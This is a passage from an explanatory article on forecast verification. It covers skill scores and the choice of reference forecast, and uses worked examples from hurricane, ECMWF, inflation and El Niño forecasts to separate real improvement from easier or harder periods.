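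The outcome uncertainty in the decomposition is the error of a chosen benchmark, which need not be the base rate, and it tracks the difficulty of a period only as well as that benchmark does. Siegert decomposed the continuous ranked probability score of temperature forecasts for 27 European summers, using two benchmarks. With the spread of temperatures over the whole period as the benchmark, outcome uncertainty was 0.215 °C and discrimination was 0.079 °C. Because temperatures had been rising, a forecast based on the previous summer did better. With that forecast as the benchmark, outcome uncertainty fell to 0.179 °C and discrimination to 0.043 °C, even though the forecasts and summers being scored were the same.

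## Skill scores: error measured against a reference forecast

The *skill score* compares a model's error with that of a reference forecast, a second forecast of the same outcomes. It is the proportional reduction in error:

**skill score = 1 − (model error / reference error).**

A perfect forecast scores 1, one that only matches the reference scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. In the starting example, the skill score against the base rate is 1 − 0.17/0.21 = 0.19. In Murphy's terms, skill against the base rate is discrimination minus calibration error, all divided by outcome uncertainty.

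The joint working group's verification guide, on the website of the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, describes skill as accounting for weather that has become easier to forecast. Whether a skill score does this depends on the reference forecast.

### When a change in difficulty cancels

The skill score stays the same if a harder period multiplies the errors of the forecast and the reference by the same factor. This can happen with quantities such as temperature. If all departures from normal double in size and the errors of both forecasts double too, both mean squared errors quadruple and their ratio does not change.

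The harder mix in the two-group example, with three quarters of the cases in group B, breaks this assumption. The model's error rises by 24%, but the base-rate forecast's error rises by only 14%, to 0.24. The skill score falls from 0.19 to 0.125, even though the model forecasts every probability correctly in both years. To keep the score at 0.19, the reference error would have to reach 0.26, but the error from always forecasting the base rate can't exceed 0.25.

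The obvious alternative is to subtract the model's error from the reference error. Both errors contain the same irreducible error, provided that both forecasts use only inputs on the same list. On average, therefore,

reference error − model error = reference's excess error − model's excess error.

The irreducible error cancels exactly in the difference between the two forecasts' errors, but not in their ratio. The difference still falls from 0.04 to 0.03 in the harder mix, because the base-rate forecast also has error beyond the irreducible part. This excess equals the variance of the true probabilities, which shrinks as one group becomes dominant.

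A reference that is equally wrong about every kind of case avoids this. Suppose the analyst keeps a crude frozen model, with its own intact copy of the inputs, that forecasts 0.2 for group A and 0.4 for group B.

| Situation | Model error | Base-rate error | Skill against base rate | Crude model's error | Crude model's error − model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
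| Harder mix | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.125 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Noisier outcomes, refitted model | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Broken input | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.18 | −0.03 |
| Miscalibration | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.18 | −0.03 |

Skill against the base rate falls in all four cases and is zero in three of them. The last column changes only when the model itself gets worse. This reference is unusually convenient because its forecasts are 0.1 away from the true probabilities in every row. If the reference had forecast 0.1 and 0.4 instead, its excess error would have risen from 0.005 to 0.0075 in the harder mix, and the difference would have changed slightly.

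Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, also prefers differences or raw scores to ratios. One objection is that a skill score of 1 requires foreseeing every outcome, which is usually impossible. In the harder mix, no forecast from the same inputs could score above 0.125. A fairer scale would assign 1 to the best possible probability forecast, and the model in the example would then score 1 in both years. But as Wheatcroft acknowledges, nobody can expect to know what that forecast would have scored.

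### Choosing a reference

The usual references in meteorology are climatology, which is the long-run frequency of the event for the place and season, and persistence, which repeats the latest observation. Other fields also use simple statistical models, and sometimes a crowd's average forecast or a prediction market price.

| Reference | What a rise in its error can reveal | Why its error can change for other reasons |
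|---|---|---|
| Base rate or climatology | The base rate moved towards 50%, or a quantity became more variable | The mix of cases shifts, or the long-run record goes out of date |
| Persistence | Outcomes became less steady from one period to the next | The latest outcome arrives later, or with recording errors |
| Simple statistical model | Basic inputs carry less information about the outcome | Its coefficients go out of date, or refitting improves them |
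| Crowd or market price | Well-informed people also found the outcomes harder to predict | Participants leave, learn, or start copying the model |

If a quantity has variance σ² and a correlation of r between one period's value and the next, climatology, which always forecasts the mean, has a mean squared error of σ², and persistence has an error of 2(1 − r)σ². Climatology's error therefore depends only on the variance, while persistence's also depends on the correlation, and persistence is better only when r is above 0.5. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, considers a weighted average of the two. With the best weights, its error is (1 − r²)σ², which is never higher than the error of either forecast alone.

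Suppose r falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and the variance stays the same. The error of persistence rises from 0.4σ² to σ², while the error of climatology stays at σ². If a model's error stays at 0.3σ², its skill against climatology stays at 0.70, but its skill against persistence rises from 0.25 to 0.70. Only the second comparison shows that the model kept its accuracy while the latest value became a worse predictor of the next. Weather services use references like these to judge hurricane and medium-range forecasts.

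Crowds and markets can have information that the model lacks, such as news reports. Their error can therefore be lower than the irreducible error for the model's inputs, so subtracting it from the model's error no longer cancels the noise exactly. Market prices have still proved useful in forecasting tournaments as a measure of how hard a question was.

### Skill that comes from pooling

Using a single base rate as the reference for all cases can make a forecaster look skilful for knowing only which group each case belongs to. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, show this with an imaginary planet with two small islands, where forecasters can do no better than state each island's usual spread of temperatures.

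Hamill and Juras simulated daily maximum temperatures on two islands, with 40,000 days on each island for each value of α. Each day's maximum is a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of α on the first island and −α on the second. Each forecast consists of 100 further draws from the same island's distribution, independent of the day's actual temperature. The event is a temperature above zero, and its forecast probability is the share of the 100 draws above zero.

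The forecasts have no skill on either island, but the pooled skill score rises as the islands' climates move apart. The set-up implies a pooled Brier skill score of about 0.46 when α is 1 and 0.91 when α is 2. This happens because the reference forecast is the pooled base rate of 0.5 for both islands, although with α at 1 the event happens on 84% of days on one island and 16% on the other. The forecasts easily beat that reference because they differ between the islands.

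Pooling also gives more weight to places where the outcome is less certain. In slides on the same work, Hamill and Juras consider two locations that both get a 5% forecast of heavy rain and stay dry. The usual chance is 5% at the first and 25% at the second, so the skill scores are 0 and 0.96. Their average is 0.48, but the pooled score is 0.923, because the second location accounts for 96% of the total reference error.

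In a further simulation that bears more directly on trends, Hamill and Juras redefined the event as a temperature above 2 and gave both islands an average of 0. Forecasts were still useless on the first island, but on the second they had a correlation of 0.9 with the actual temperature. Hamill and Juras then tripled the spread of temperatures on the second island, which raised the frequency of the event there from 3% to 26%. They scored yes-or-no forecasts with the equitable threat score, which is the share of forecast or observed events that were correctly forecast, adjusted for hits expected by chance.

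The second island's score rose from 0.42 to 0.53, while the first island's stayed at about zero, so the average of the two rose from 0.21 to 0.27. The pooled score rose much more, from 0.19 to 0.50, because over 98% of the correct forecasts of the event now came from the second island. If the two settings had been successive years, the pooled scores would have suggested a large improvement in forecasting, even though most of the change was in how often the event happened.

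The effect is also large in real forecasts. Hamill and Juras scored rain forecasts for January and February from 1979 to 2003 across the contiguous United States, using a threshold of 5 mm in a day. The pooled equitable threat score was about 0.415. When they divided the country into six categories by how often such rain fell, scored each separately and averaged the results weighted by category size, the score was about 0.28.

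### Scoring within groups

Hamill and Juras's main remedy is to calculate skill scores separately within groups that have similar base rates. An analyst who wants a single figure can then average the groups' skill scores, weighted by number of cases. A less thorough fix is to calculate one overall ratio, but use each group's own base rate as its reference forecast. This removes the false skill in the first island example, but still gives more weight to the groups with less certain outcomes. A third option is to redefine the event so that it is equally common everywhere, for instance as a temperature in the top tenth for that location, though this may no longer be the event users care about.

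Although the pooled score is correct relative to a pooled climatology, Hamill and Juras argue that analysts shouldn't calculate it that way, because the differences in climate then act as a hidden variable and lead to wrong conclusions. The extra skill also makes good and mediocre forecasts look alike. When the two islands' climates differ enough, almost any forecast that accounts for the difference looks nearly perfect.

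The objection has more force outside meteorology. In the two-group example, using each group's own base rate as the reference gives errors of 0.09 in group A and 0.25 in group B, the same as the model's. The model therefore has zero skill within each group, and its original skill score of 0.19 came entirely from telling the groups apart. That is no achievement if A and B are two hospitals, because users already know which hospital a patient is in, but it is the model's purpose if they are low-risk and high-risk patients whom doctors can't easily distinguish. The groups should therefore reflect what users would know without the model. If they were built from all of the model's inputs, even a perfect model would have no skill.

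Pooling can distort a trend whenever the groups' shares change. For example, the same perfect model has zero skill within each group, but its pooled skill is 0.19 when a quarter or half of the cases are in group B, 0.125 when three quarters are, and 0.06 when nine tenths are.

The pooled trend can have the wrong sign. Suppose a different model, with additional inputs, has an error 20% below the base-rate forecast's within each group, but only 10% below it a year later. Meanwhile, group B grows from 5% of cases to 40%. Pooled skill rises from 0.26 to 0.28, although skill has fallen in both groups. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined.

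Scoring groups separately gives unstable scores when the groups are small, and because skill scores are ratios, their average can depend heavily on one extreme value. If the analyst estimates each group's base rate from the same few outcomes being scored, the reference also looks too accurate, and the model appears less skilful than it is. Hamill and Juras recommend estimating the base rates from a long separate record where one exists.

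### Inflation became both easier and harder to forecast

Error and skill moved in opposite directions in forecasts of US inflation. In *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*, Stock and Watson (2007) compared forecasting methods over 1970–1983 and 1984–2004. They estimated the models for each forecast using only data from earlier periods, but took those data from a version published in 2005.

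The benchmark was an autoregression, which forecasts inflation from its own recent past. The main competitor was a Phillips curve model, which adds unemployment as a predictor. The table shows the results for average inflation over the following four quarters, measured by the GDP price index. The last three rows are calculated from the first two.

| | 1970–1983 | 1984–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregression: root mean squared error, percentage points | 1.89 | 0.62 |
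| Phillips curve: squared error as a ratio to the autoregression's | 0.88 | 1.48 |
| Phillips curve: root mean squared error, percentage points | 1.77 | 0.75 |
| Phillips curve: skill score against the autoregression | 0.12 | −0.48 |
| Autoregression's squared error minus the Phillips curve's | 0.43 | −0.18 |

Both methods' typical errors fell by more than half, so inflation became easier to forecast in that sense. But it also became harder to improve on the simple benchmark, and a forecaster using unemployment no longer did so. Stock and Watson also tried output growth, factory capacity, building permits and other measures of economic activity. At the four-quarter horizon, every measure with results for both periods performed worse relative to the autoregression in the later period than in the earlier one.

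The Phillips curve model would appear to have improved greatly if judged only by its errors, even though its skill score collapsed. Part of the fall in the skill score is due to the smaller denominator, which makes the same difference in squared error count for about nine times as much in the second period. But the model also went from having less excess error than the autoregression to having more, and a smaller denominator cannot explain that change of sign.

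The reference forecasts were changing too. Stock and Watson split inflation into a lasting trend and temporary noise. The standard deviation of the quarterly shocks to the trend fell from 0.91 percentage points in 1960–1983 to 0.26 in 1984–2004, while that of the noise fell only from 0.66 to 0.61. With a steadier trend, averaging the last four quarters became close to the best way to forecast inflation a year ahead from its past values. This naive forecast had 6% more squared error than the autoregression in the first period and 11% less in the second. Measured against the naive forecast, the Phillips curve model's skill fell even further, from 0.17 to −0.66.

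Another model in the study used coefficients that two other economists had estimated from data up to 1971. With those coefficients unchanged, it forecast poorly in the late 1970s and early 1980s but remarkably well after 1984, when the trend had become about as steady as it was in the 1950s and 1960s. Stock and Watson therefore warn against any benchmark with fixed coefficients and suggest re-estimating them on a moving ten-year window. This keeps the benchmark competitive, but a model's skill score can then fall because the benchmark has improved.

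The standard errors of the relative errors are large, at 0.05 to 0.20 for four-quarter forecasts with the simpler methods, and other economists have argued that the statistical evidence for a breakdown of the Phillips curve is not conclusive. The finding also depends on the benchmark. *Has U.S. Inflation Really Become Harder to Forecast?* confirms it for an ordinary autoregression, but detects little change in forecast accuracy when the benchmark is a "noncausal" model, in which current inflation can also depend on future values. The paper argues that the noncausal model describes US inflation better and is therefore the right benchmark.

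### Hedging, small denominators and convenient references

Dividing by the reference error can make a proper scoring rule improper, because the reference error often depends on the outcomes being forecast. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper.

Suppose a forecaster believes that each of ten independent cases has a 0.3 chance of the event, and the reference forecast is the base rate among those ten. The reference error is usually smallest in batches with few events, so her errors in those batches affect the skill score more. The score is undefined when all the outcomes in a batch are the same. If those batches are excluded, she maximizes her expected skill by forecasting about 0.27 instead of 0.3. With 100 cases, her best forecast is about 0.296, so she has almost no incentive to understate the probability.

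Jolliffe and Stephenson point out in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that the Brier skill score is proper again if the base rate comes from separate data, because the analyst can then set the reference error in advance. Averaging the skill scores of many small groups does not remove the distortion, which depends on the size of each group rather than the total.

Even when forecasts come from a computer model and no forecaster has a motive to hedge, an improper score can lead a team to choose the version with the less accurate probabilities. *Scoring probabilistic forecasts* argues more generally that only proper scores evaluate probability forecasts consistently, whether or not anyone is trying to influence a forecaster.

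Ratios are also biased in small samples. Wheatcroft considers two equally good forecasters with independent, normally distributed errors. If one serves as the reference for the other, the expected skill score based on squared error is −2/(N − 2) rather than zero, where N is the number of forecasts. The expected score is −0.25 with ten forecasts and −0.02 with 100. The simple difference in error does not have this bias.

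When events are rare, the reference error is tiny, so the ratio is especially sensitive to small changes in the base rate. Against a base rate of 0.7%, the Michigan hospital-infection model's skill would be about −22 in the first year and −26 in the second. If the first year's base rate had been 0.6%, its skill that year would also have been about −26. A drop of a tenth of a percentage point in the base rate would therefore lower the skill score as much as the whole rise in the model's error. In such cases the raw errors are easier to interpret.

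Finally, anyone can get a higher skill score by choosing a weaker reference. In the starting example, guessing "yes" at random 30% of the time and "no" otherwise gives an expected Brier score of 0.42. The model's skill is 0.60 against those guesses, compared with 0.19 against the base rate. Even a forecaster who always says 0.5 has a skill of 0.40 against random guessing, compared with −0.19 against the base rate. Jolliffe and Stephenson conclude that there is no single absolute benchmark for skill. They suggest requiring a forecast to beat the best of all the unskilled alternatives, or dropping the word "skill" and comparing the scores of different systems.

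When tracking forecasts over time, it is safest to choose the reference before the outcomes are known and to publish the raw errors of both the forecast and the reference alongside any ratio. Hamill and Juras add an easy test of the calculation, which is to score a forecast that uses only climatology and check that its skill is zero.

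## How weather services separate better forecasts from easier weather

In 2025, the US National Hurricane Center's forecasts of wind speed in Atlantic storms had much larger errors than usual, while many of its eastern Pacific forecasts were the most accurate on record. In *Forecast Verification Report*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) conclude from the errors of two simple reference forecasts that Atlantic wind speeds were unusually hard to forecast that year and that eastern Pacific storms were easier to forecast than normal.

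While a storm is active, the Center issues a forecast every six hours, giving the storm's position and maximum wind speed at eight lead times from 12 to 120 hours. After the season, its analysts compare these forecasts with the "best track", a smoothed reconstruction of each storm. Track error is the distance between the forecast and best-track positions, and intensity error is the absolute difference between the forecast and best-track wind speeds.

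### The no-skill baselines

The reference forecast for track is CLIPER5, a statistical model whose name stands for climatology and persistence. It extrapolates from the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms, and uses no information about the surrounding atmosphere. The Atlantic version is based on storms from 1931 to 2004. Since CLIPER5 does not improve from year to year, the Center takes unusually low CLIPER5 errors as a sign that the season's storms were easier to forecast.

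SHIFOR5 is the equivalent model for intensity. Storms weaken over land, so the Center adjusts the SHIFOR5 forecast wherever CLIPER5's forecast track crosses a coast. The result, Decay-SHIFOR5, has been the intensity baseline since 2006.

Analysts can run CLIPER5 either on the position and motion that forecasters had at the time or on the best track. Errors are substantially lower with the best track because its data are cleaner. The Center uses the real-time data when it scores official forecasts, so that the forecast and the baseline start from the same imperfect information.

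### Larger errors with undiminished skill

The 2025 Atlantic season had three Category 5 hurricanes, the second-highest number on record, and 23 episodes of rapid intensification, in which a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. These episodes accounted for about 10% of all forecasts, an unusually high share. Official intensity errors at lead times of 60 to 120 hours were 40–50% above their average for the previous five years. Decay-SHIFOR5's errors were up to 90% above its own five-year average.

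At 120 hours, the official error was 20.4 knots and the baseline error was 37.8 knots. The averages for 2020–2024 were 13.6 and 19.9 knots. The skill scores are therefore

2025: 1 − 20.4/37.8 = 0.46

2020–2024: 1 − 13.6/19.9 = 0.32.

The official error rose by half, but the baseline error nearly doubled, so skill went up.

A gain of that size is weak evidence of improvement because the 2025 figure comes from only 64 forecasts, many for the same few storms. The official forecasts at 120 hours were also 8.8 knots too low on average, compared with 1.6 knots too low in the previous five years. Some of that bias may be excess error, which doesn't show in the skill score because the baseline's error grew even more. At 24 hours, where there were 191 forecasts, skill was 31% in both periods. Overall, the evidence suggests that the Center forecast intensity about as well as before, in a much harder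 season.

The Center also sets performance targets in raw units under a US law on government results. The 2025 goal for Atlantic intensity at 48 hours was an average error of 10 knots, and the actual error was 13.7. The Center missed the target even though its skill was slightly above its average for the previous five years, which would have produced an error of 14.0 knots on the 2025 storms. Meeting the target would have required a skill of 57%, compared with the five-year average of 39%.

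In the eastern Pacific, by contrast, 48-hour intensity forecasts had their lowest error on record, but the baseline error was also 19% below its five-year average, which suggests that the storms were easier to forecast.

The table compares the two basins at 48 hours. Its last column, calculated from the others, applies each basin's 2020–2024 skill to the 2025 baseline error.

| Intensity at 48 hours | Official error (knots) | Baseline error (knots) | Skill | Error expected at 2020–2024 skill (knots) |
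|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 2020–2024 | 10.0 | 16.5 | 39% | – |
| Atlantic, 2025 | 13.7 | 23.1 | 41% | 14.0 |
| Eastern Pacific, 2020–2024 | 12.9 | 19.2 | 33% | – |
| Eastern Pacific, 2025 | 10.1 | 15.5 | 35% | 10.4 |

The eastern Pacific error fell by 2.8 knots, and easier storms account for about 2.5 knots of that drop. Like any comparison of skill scores, the calculation assumes that harder storms increase both errors by the same factor.

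Track forecasts in the eastern Pacific set records at every lead time from 24 to 120 hours, but easier storms explain only part of the improvement. At 24 hours, the average error fell from 33.6 to 27.7 nautical miles, and by the same calculation, easier tracks account for a little under half of the fall. At 120 hours, the official error fell by 26% and CLIPER5's by 1%, so nearly all of the improvement counts as skill.

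A season can also be easy for track forecasts but hard for intensity forecasts. The Center's track errors tend to be smaller for strong storms, and they were low for Hurricane Humberto in 2025, but its intensity errors were large because the storm strengthened so quickly. A single measure of the season's difficulty would not show this difference, which is a good reason to use separate baselines for track and intensity.

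### Do the baselines measure difficulty?

Critics have argued that CLIPER5 and Decay-SHIFOR5 are poor measures of difficulty and the Center should use a consensus of forecasting models instead. The Center's reply draws on an unpublished study of the 1990–2009 seasons, in which CLIPER5's annual errors explained 67% of the variance in the official track errors at 24 hours, 40% at 72 hours and 23% at 120 hours. Decay-SHIFOR5's errors explained 50–69% of the variance in the official intensity errors at all lead times. Cangialosi and colleagues conclude that the baselines are suitable, if imperfect, for judging a whole season.

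Even a perfect measure of difficulty would not explain all the variance, because the official forecasts were also improving over those years. But 23% is low, equivalent to a correlation of only about 0.48. This is probably because some storms that are hard for CLIPER5 to forecast are easier for a modern forecaster. CLIPER5 extrapolates a storm's motion, so it will miss a sharp turn that may be easy to forecast with good data on the steering winds. CLIPER5 is therefore more convincing as a measure of difficulty a day ahead than five days ahead.

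The baselines also don't account for changes in the information available to forecasters. Between 2021 and 2025, official Atlantic track forecasts were more accurate when US coastal watches and warnings were in effect. The Center believes this is because it had more observations of those storms, including from aircraft. A season with more storms near the US coast could therefore have lower official errors without a matching fall in CLIPER5's errors.

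A consensus of models would reflect some of these differences, since it uses data on the current atmosphere, but it also gets better whenever its member models do. If official forecasts improved at the same rate, their skill relative to the consensus would stay flat. A consensus is better suited to showing how much forecasters add to the models. In the 2025 Atlantic season, for example, official intensity forecasts at 48 hours had 13% less error than a leading consensus on the same cases.

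### Identical sets of forecasts

Cangialosi and colleagues publish only *homogeneous* comparisons between models, in which every model is scored on the same forecast cases. The 2025 comparison includes an AI system from Google DeepMind that was not available for the first two Atlantic storms, so the comparison leaves those storms out for every model.

The official track error at 48 hours was 53.4 nautical miles over all 148 Atlantic forecasts, but 49.2 over the 135 forecasts used in the comparison with DeepMind. DeepMind's error on those 135 was 41.4. Comparing that with the official error for the full season would have inflated DeepMind's lead from 7.8 nautical miles to 12.0. In the eastern Pacific at 120 hours, the same mistake would have reduced it from 24.6 to 12.9.

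These figures also test the baseline. Subtracting the totals shows that the official error on the 13 omitted Atlantic forecasts averaged about 97 nautical miles, roughly twice the error on the rest. Yet CLIPER5's error was about 186 on the omitted forecasts and 191 on the others, so by that measure they were no harder. The 18 omitted eastern Pacific forecasts cast even more doubt on the baseline. CLIPER5's error was larger on them than on the others, at about 461 nautical miles against 404, but the official error was much smaller, at 68 against 112.

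This fits the Center's warning that the baselines are probably less useful for small samples, such as a single storm. The warning may matter for the next verification report, because only one of the ten named storms in the 2026 Atlantic season became a hurricane, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). The Atlantic intensity figures for strong storms will therefore depend almost entirely on that hurricane.

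### A frozen forecasting system as the reference

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has a much more capable reference, based on a reconstruction of past weather called ERA5. ECMWF makes ERA5 by running historical observations through a fixed version of its forecasting system from 2016. Forecasts that start from ERA5 and use the same fixed system show how well an unimproved model would have done on any given day. They have the same role as the crude frozen model in the two-group example, whose error rose when the cases became harder but stayed the same when the main model broke.

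ECMWF needed such a reference to interpret a fall in the skill of its rainfall forecasts that began in 2022. One of its main measures is the lead time at which a rainfall skill score drops below 45%, usually three to four days. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, attribute the fall to year-to-year variation in the weather, because skill also fell in the ERA5 forecasts, which a fault in the operational model could not have affected.

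The skill of the operational forecasts has since recovered, and so has their lead over ERA5, which is now close to its highest level. The recovery in the lead implies that it had shrunk, so harder weather may not explain all of the earlier fall in skill.

Comparison with ERA5 can also show that a record low error is partly due to more predictable weather. ECMWF's average error for the position of tropical cyclones three days ahead recently fell to slightly under 150 km, its lowest value so far. But relative to ERA5, the error had been roughly constant for several years. Haiden and colleagues therefore attribute the record to a combination of higher predictability in the latest season and the model upgrades of recent years. The constant relative error suggests that the upgrades had reduced the error earlier, and that the latest drop came from storms that were easier to forecast. ECMWF's advisory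 committee welcomed the record without mentioning predictability in its assessment, which was published with Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025*.

Persistence forecasts, which assume that conditions won't change, provide a second check. ECMWF's error for six-day forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns reached a record low in both hemispheres. In the southern hemisphere, the persistence error had also fallen, so steadier weather probably helped. In the northern hemisphere, the persistence error had risen, which makes the improvement there more convincing.

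Weather services can also divide the error by how much the weather varies. Haiden (2026) does this in *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* for temperature forecasts five days ahead, whose raw errors are largest over continental areas at high latitudes. The adjustment is similar to using climatology as the reference and has the same weakness, which is that more variable weather is not always harder to predict.

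### Dressing a single forecast

ECMWF's main product is an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, whose spread indicates how uncertain the outcome is. ERA5 supplies only a single forecast for this comparison. A single forecast scores poorly on the continuous ranked probability score because it expresses no uncertainty, so a direct comparison would exaggerate the ensemble's advantage.

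ECMWF therefore "dresses" the ERA5 forecast, using the mean and standard deviation of its errors over the previous 30 days to turn the single value into a normal distribution. Suppose ERA5 forecasts 12 °C, and its errors over those 30 days averaged 0.5 °C too warm, with a standard deviation of 2 °C. The dressed forecast is then a normal distribution centred on 11.5 °C with the same standard deviation.

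If the errors continue to follow that distribution, the expected score is 2/√π, or 1.13 °C, for the dressed forecast and 2√(2/π), or 1.60 °C, for the single value of 11.5 °C. Omitting the dressing would therefore raise the reference error by 41% without any change in the underlying forecast.

Haiden and colleagues call the dressed forecast a challenging benchmark because it is a continuous distribution, while the ensemble has only 50 members. This puts the ensemble at a small disadvantage, since 50 random draws from the correct distribution have an expected score about 2% worse than the distribution itself. The dressed forecast also has a disadvantage, because its width depends on the past month and adjusts slowly when the weather becomes more or less predictable.

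ECMWF's ensemble improved sharply relative to this benchmark after an upgrade in November 2024. Haiden and Chevallier describe the gain as the largest in these scores from a single upgrade since 2011. The improvement is clear in forecasts five days ahead. Scores for forecasts ten days ahead vary more from year to year and began rising from a recent dip, so it is harder to tell how much of the rise came from the upgrade.

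ECMWF also compared the new version directly with the one it replaced. For winter temperatures in the northern hemisphere, the new version's error was 11% lower one day ahead and 2% lower ten days ahead. This is the strongest kind of evidence about a particular upgrade, because both versions forecast the same weather. But it covers only two versions, whereas ERA5 is a common reference for many years of upgrades.

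### How constant is ERA5?

ERA5 uses a fixed forecasting system, but the observations fed into it change as satellites begin and end their missions and the number of weather balloon and aircraft reports varies. Better observations give the forecasts more accurate starting conditions, so forecast error can fall even if the weather is no easier to predict.

Suppose that new satellite data reduce the operational error from 2.0 to 1.8 and the ERA5 error from 2.5 to 2.25. The skill score stays at 0.20. An analyst who assumed that ERA5 was constant would conclude that the weather had become easier to forecast, when both systems had better data. Losing an important satellite would raise both errors and look like harder weather.

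Whether this is a flaw depends on which inputs define irreducible error. If they are whatever observations were available at the time, better observations do make the weather more predictable, and ERA5 should reflect that. If the question is whether the whole service has improved, including its satellites, the comparison with ERA5 leaves out part of the improvement. The problem is probably small over two or three years and more serious over several decades.

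Haiden and colleagues claim only that ERA5 allows them to filter out "some of the effects" of atmospheric variations. A newer system may also forecast certain kinds of weather better than the 2016 version does. Its lead over ERA5 would then grow in years when that weather was common, even without an upgrade.

ERA5 has an advantage over purely statistical references because its forecasts rely on atmospheric physics, which does not change. CLIPER5 relies on how storms behaved up to 2004, so if storms now behave differently, its errors will rise and the Hurricane Center will appear more skilful. Stock and Watson's warning about benchmarks with fixed coefficients also applies to CLIPER5. Machine-learned weather models may have a related problem, since Haiden and colleagues found that their lead over physics-based models tends to shrink unless they are retrained.

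The measurement of outcomes can also change. Forecasting centres often score their forecasts against their own *analysis*, an estimate of the actual weather that combines observations with a short forecast. In the tropics, a smoother analysis can lower the measured error. When each centre used its own analysis, ECMWF did not have the lowest error for some tropical wind forecasts two days ahead, but when the centres used direct observations, it had the smallest overall error. An upgrade that changes the analysis could therefore alter the scores without making the forecasts more useful.

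ECMWF will eventually need to replace its reference. Its next reconstruction, ERA6, uses a version of the forecasting system close to the 2024 one, according to a presentation by Chevallier, Clare and Lang (2026). Switching from ERA5 to ERA6 would make ECMWF's skill appear to drop, because the new reference should be harder to beat. ECMWF can avoid this by scoring both references over the same years and adjusting for the difference before joining the two series.

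### Worse El Niño forecasts, or a harder decade?

Weather services use a frozen reference to see how an old system would have done on recent weather. They can also run a *hindcast*, which tests a recent system on past weather using only the information available at the time.

Climate scientists used hindcasts to investigate an apparent decline in forecasts of El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific that affects weather around the world. La Niña is the corresponding cool phase. In *Skill of Real-Time Seasonal ENSO Model Predictions During 2002-11*, Barnston, Tippett and colleagues (2012) examined real-time forecasts of surface temperature in the east-central tropical Pacific, issued by 20 models between 2002 and 2011. Twelve were dynamical models, which simulate the physics of the ocean and atmosphere, and eight were statistical.

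The forecasts were somewhat less skilful than those of the less advanced models of the 1980s and 1990s. Because both the models and the decade differed in that comparison, the study used hindcasts for 1981–2011 to compare the same models across decades.

The study measured skill as the correlation between forecast and observed temperatures. In slides on the study, Barnston and colleagues show this correlation over sliding windows of nine and three years. The nine-year correlations were low in the early 1990s and again in the 2000s. The three-year correlations were particularly low for 1993–1995 and 2004–2007. The models' skill had therefore dropped and recovered before the 2000s, which is hard to explain by a lasting decline in model quality.

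Barnston and colleagues attribute the poor periods to low variability. El Niño events in the 1980s and 1990s warmed the eastern tropical Pacific by as much as 3.5 °C, while those between 2000 and 2010 stayed well below 2 °C. To see why this matters, treat the temperature as the sum of a predictable signal and unpredictable noise. A model that forecasts the signal perfectly has a correlation with the outcome of

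signal standard deviation / √(signal variance + noise variance).

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 °C and the model predicts the signal perfectly. If the signal's standard deviation is 1.0 °C, the correlation between forecasts and outcomes is 0.86. If the signal's standard deviation falls to 0.6 °C, the correlation falls to 0.71, even though the model is just as good and its typical error is still 0.6 °C.

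The quiet decade was therefore harder to forecast as measured by correlation, but not necessarily as measured by raw error. In this example, the error of a climatology forecast falls from 1.17 °C to 0.85 °C. The quiet decade would count as easier under the Hurricane Center's rule, which treats low baseline errors as a sign of an easy season. Both conclusions can hold because it was easier to forecast the temperature closely but harder to improve on climatology. US inflation after 1984 followed the same pattern.

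One reason for caution about the hindcast result is that developers may have adjusted their models using the same past data that the hindcasts test them on. NOAA's *How good have models been at predicting #ENSO in the 21st century* (2025) describes forecasts of the future as the purest test for this reason. Comparing real-time forecasts for 2002–2011 with hindcasts for earlier decades would therefore tend to favour the earlier decades. The sliding correlations largely avoid this problem if they compare hindcasts with other hindcasts, though developers may still have paid more attention to the large El Niño events of the 1980s and 1990s.

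The other reason is the small number of years. According to the slides, if the true correlation is 0.6, a sample of nine years will give a value between −0.11 and 0.90 in 95% of cases, while a sample of 30 will give one between 0.31 and 0.79. Having 20 models does not help much, because they were all tested on the same nine years. A low correlation in one decade could therefore be partly bad luck, which would not mean that the models had got worse.

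Barnston and colleagues conclude that El Niño forecasts had been gradually improving, but that changes in predictability from decade to decade outweighed the improvement. Comparing dynamical and statistical models supports the conclusion that forecasts were improving. In 2002–2011, the dynamical models did better by a statistically significant margin at the time of year when forecasting is hardest. Barnston (2015), in *Evolution of ENSO Prediction over the Past 40 Years*, writes that dynamical models gradually became more skilful over the 2000s and 2010s, while statistical models mostly did not. Since both kinds of model were forecasting the same ocean conditions, the difficulty of the decade alone cannot easily explain why the dynamical models improved more.

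In *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, ECMWF similarly attributes the modest skill of its 2025 seasonal forecasts partly to the absence of a strong El Niño or La Niña. The following year brought a very strong El Niño, which NOAA says it accurately predicted months in advance. A strong event provides a large signal, so this success alone does not show that the models had improved since the 2000s.

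A fairer comparison is with another strong event, the El Niño of 1982–83. Barnston recalls that it took scientists almost completely by surprise, and that most experts still had not recognised it in October 1982, when it was already strong. He blames a lack of reliable data. Some ship measurements were so far above normal that scientists took them for errors.

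## Estimating how predictable the outcomes were

Reference forecasts show only indirectly whether a period was hard to forecast. A more ambitious approach is to estimate the irreducible error and subtract it from the model's error to get the excess. Nobody observes the true probabilities, so every such estimate relies on an assumption. Analysts can often tell whether the estimate would be too high or too low if that assumption failed. An estimate that is too high makes the model look better than it is, because it treats some of the model's mistakes as noise.

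### Cases that look alike

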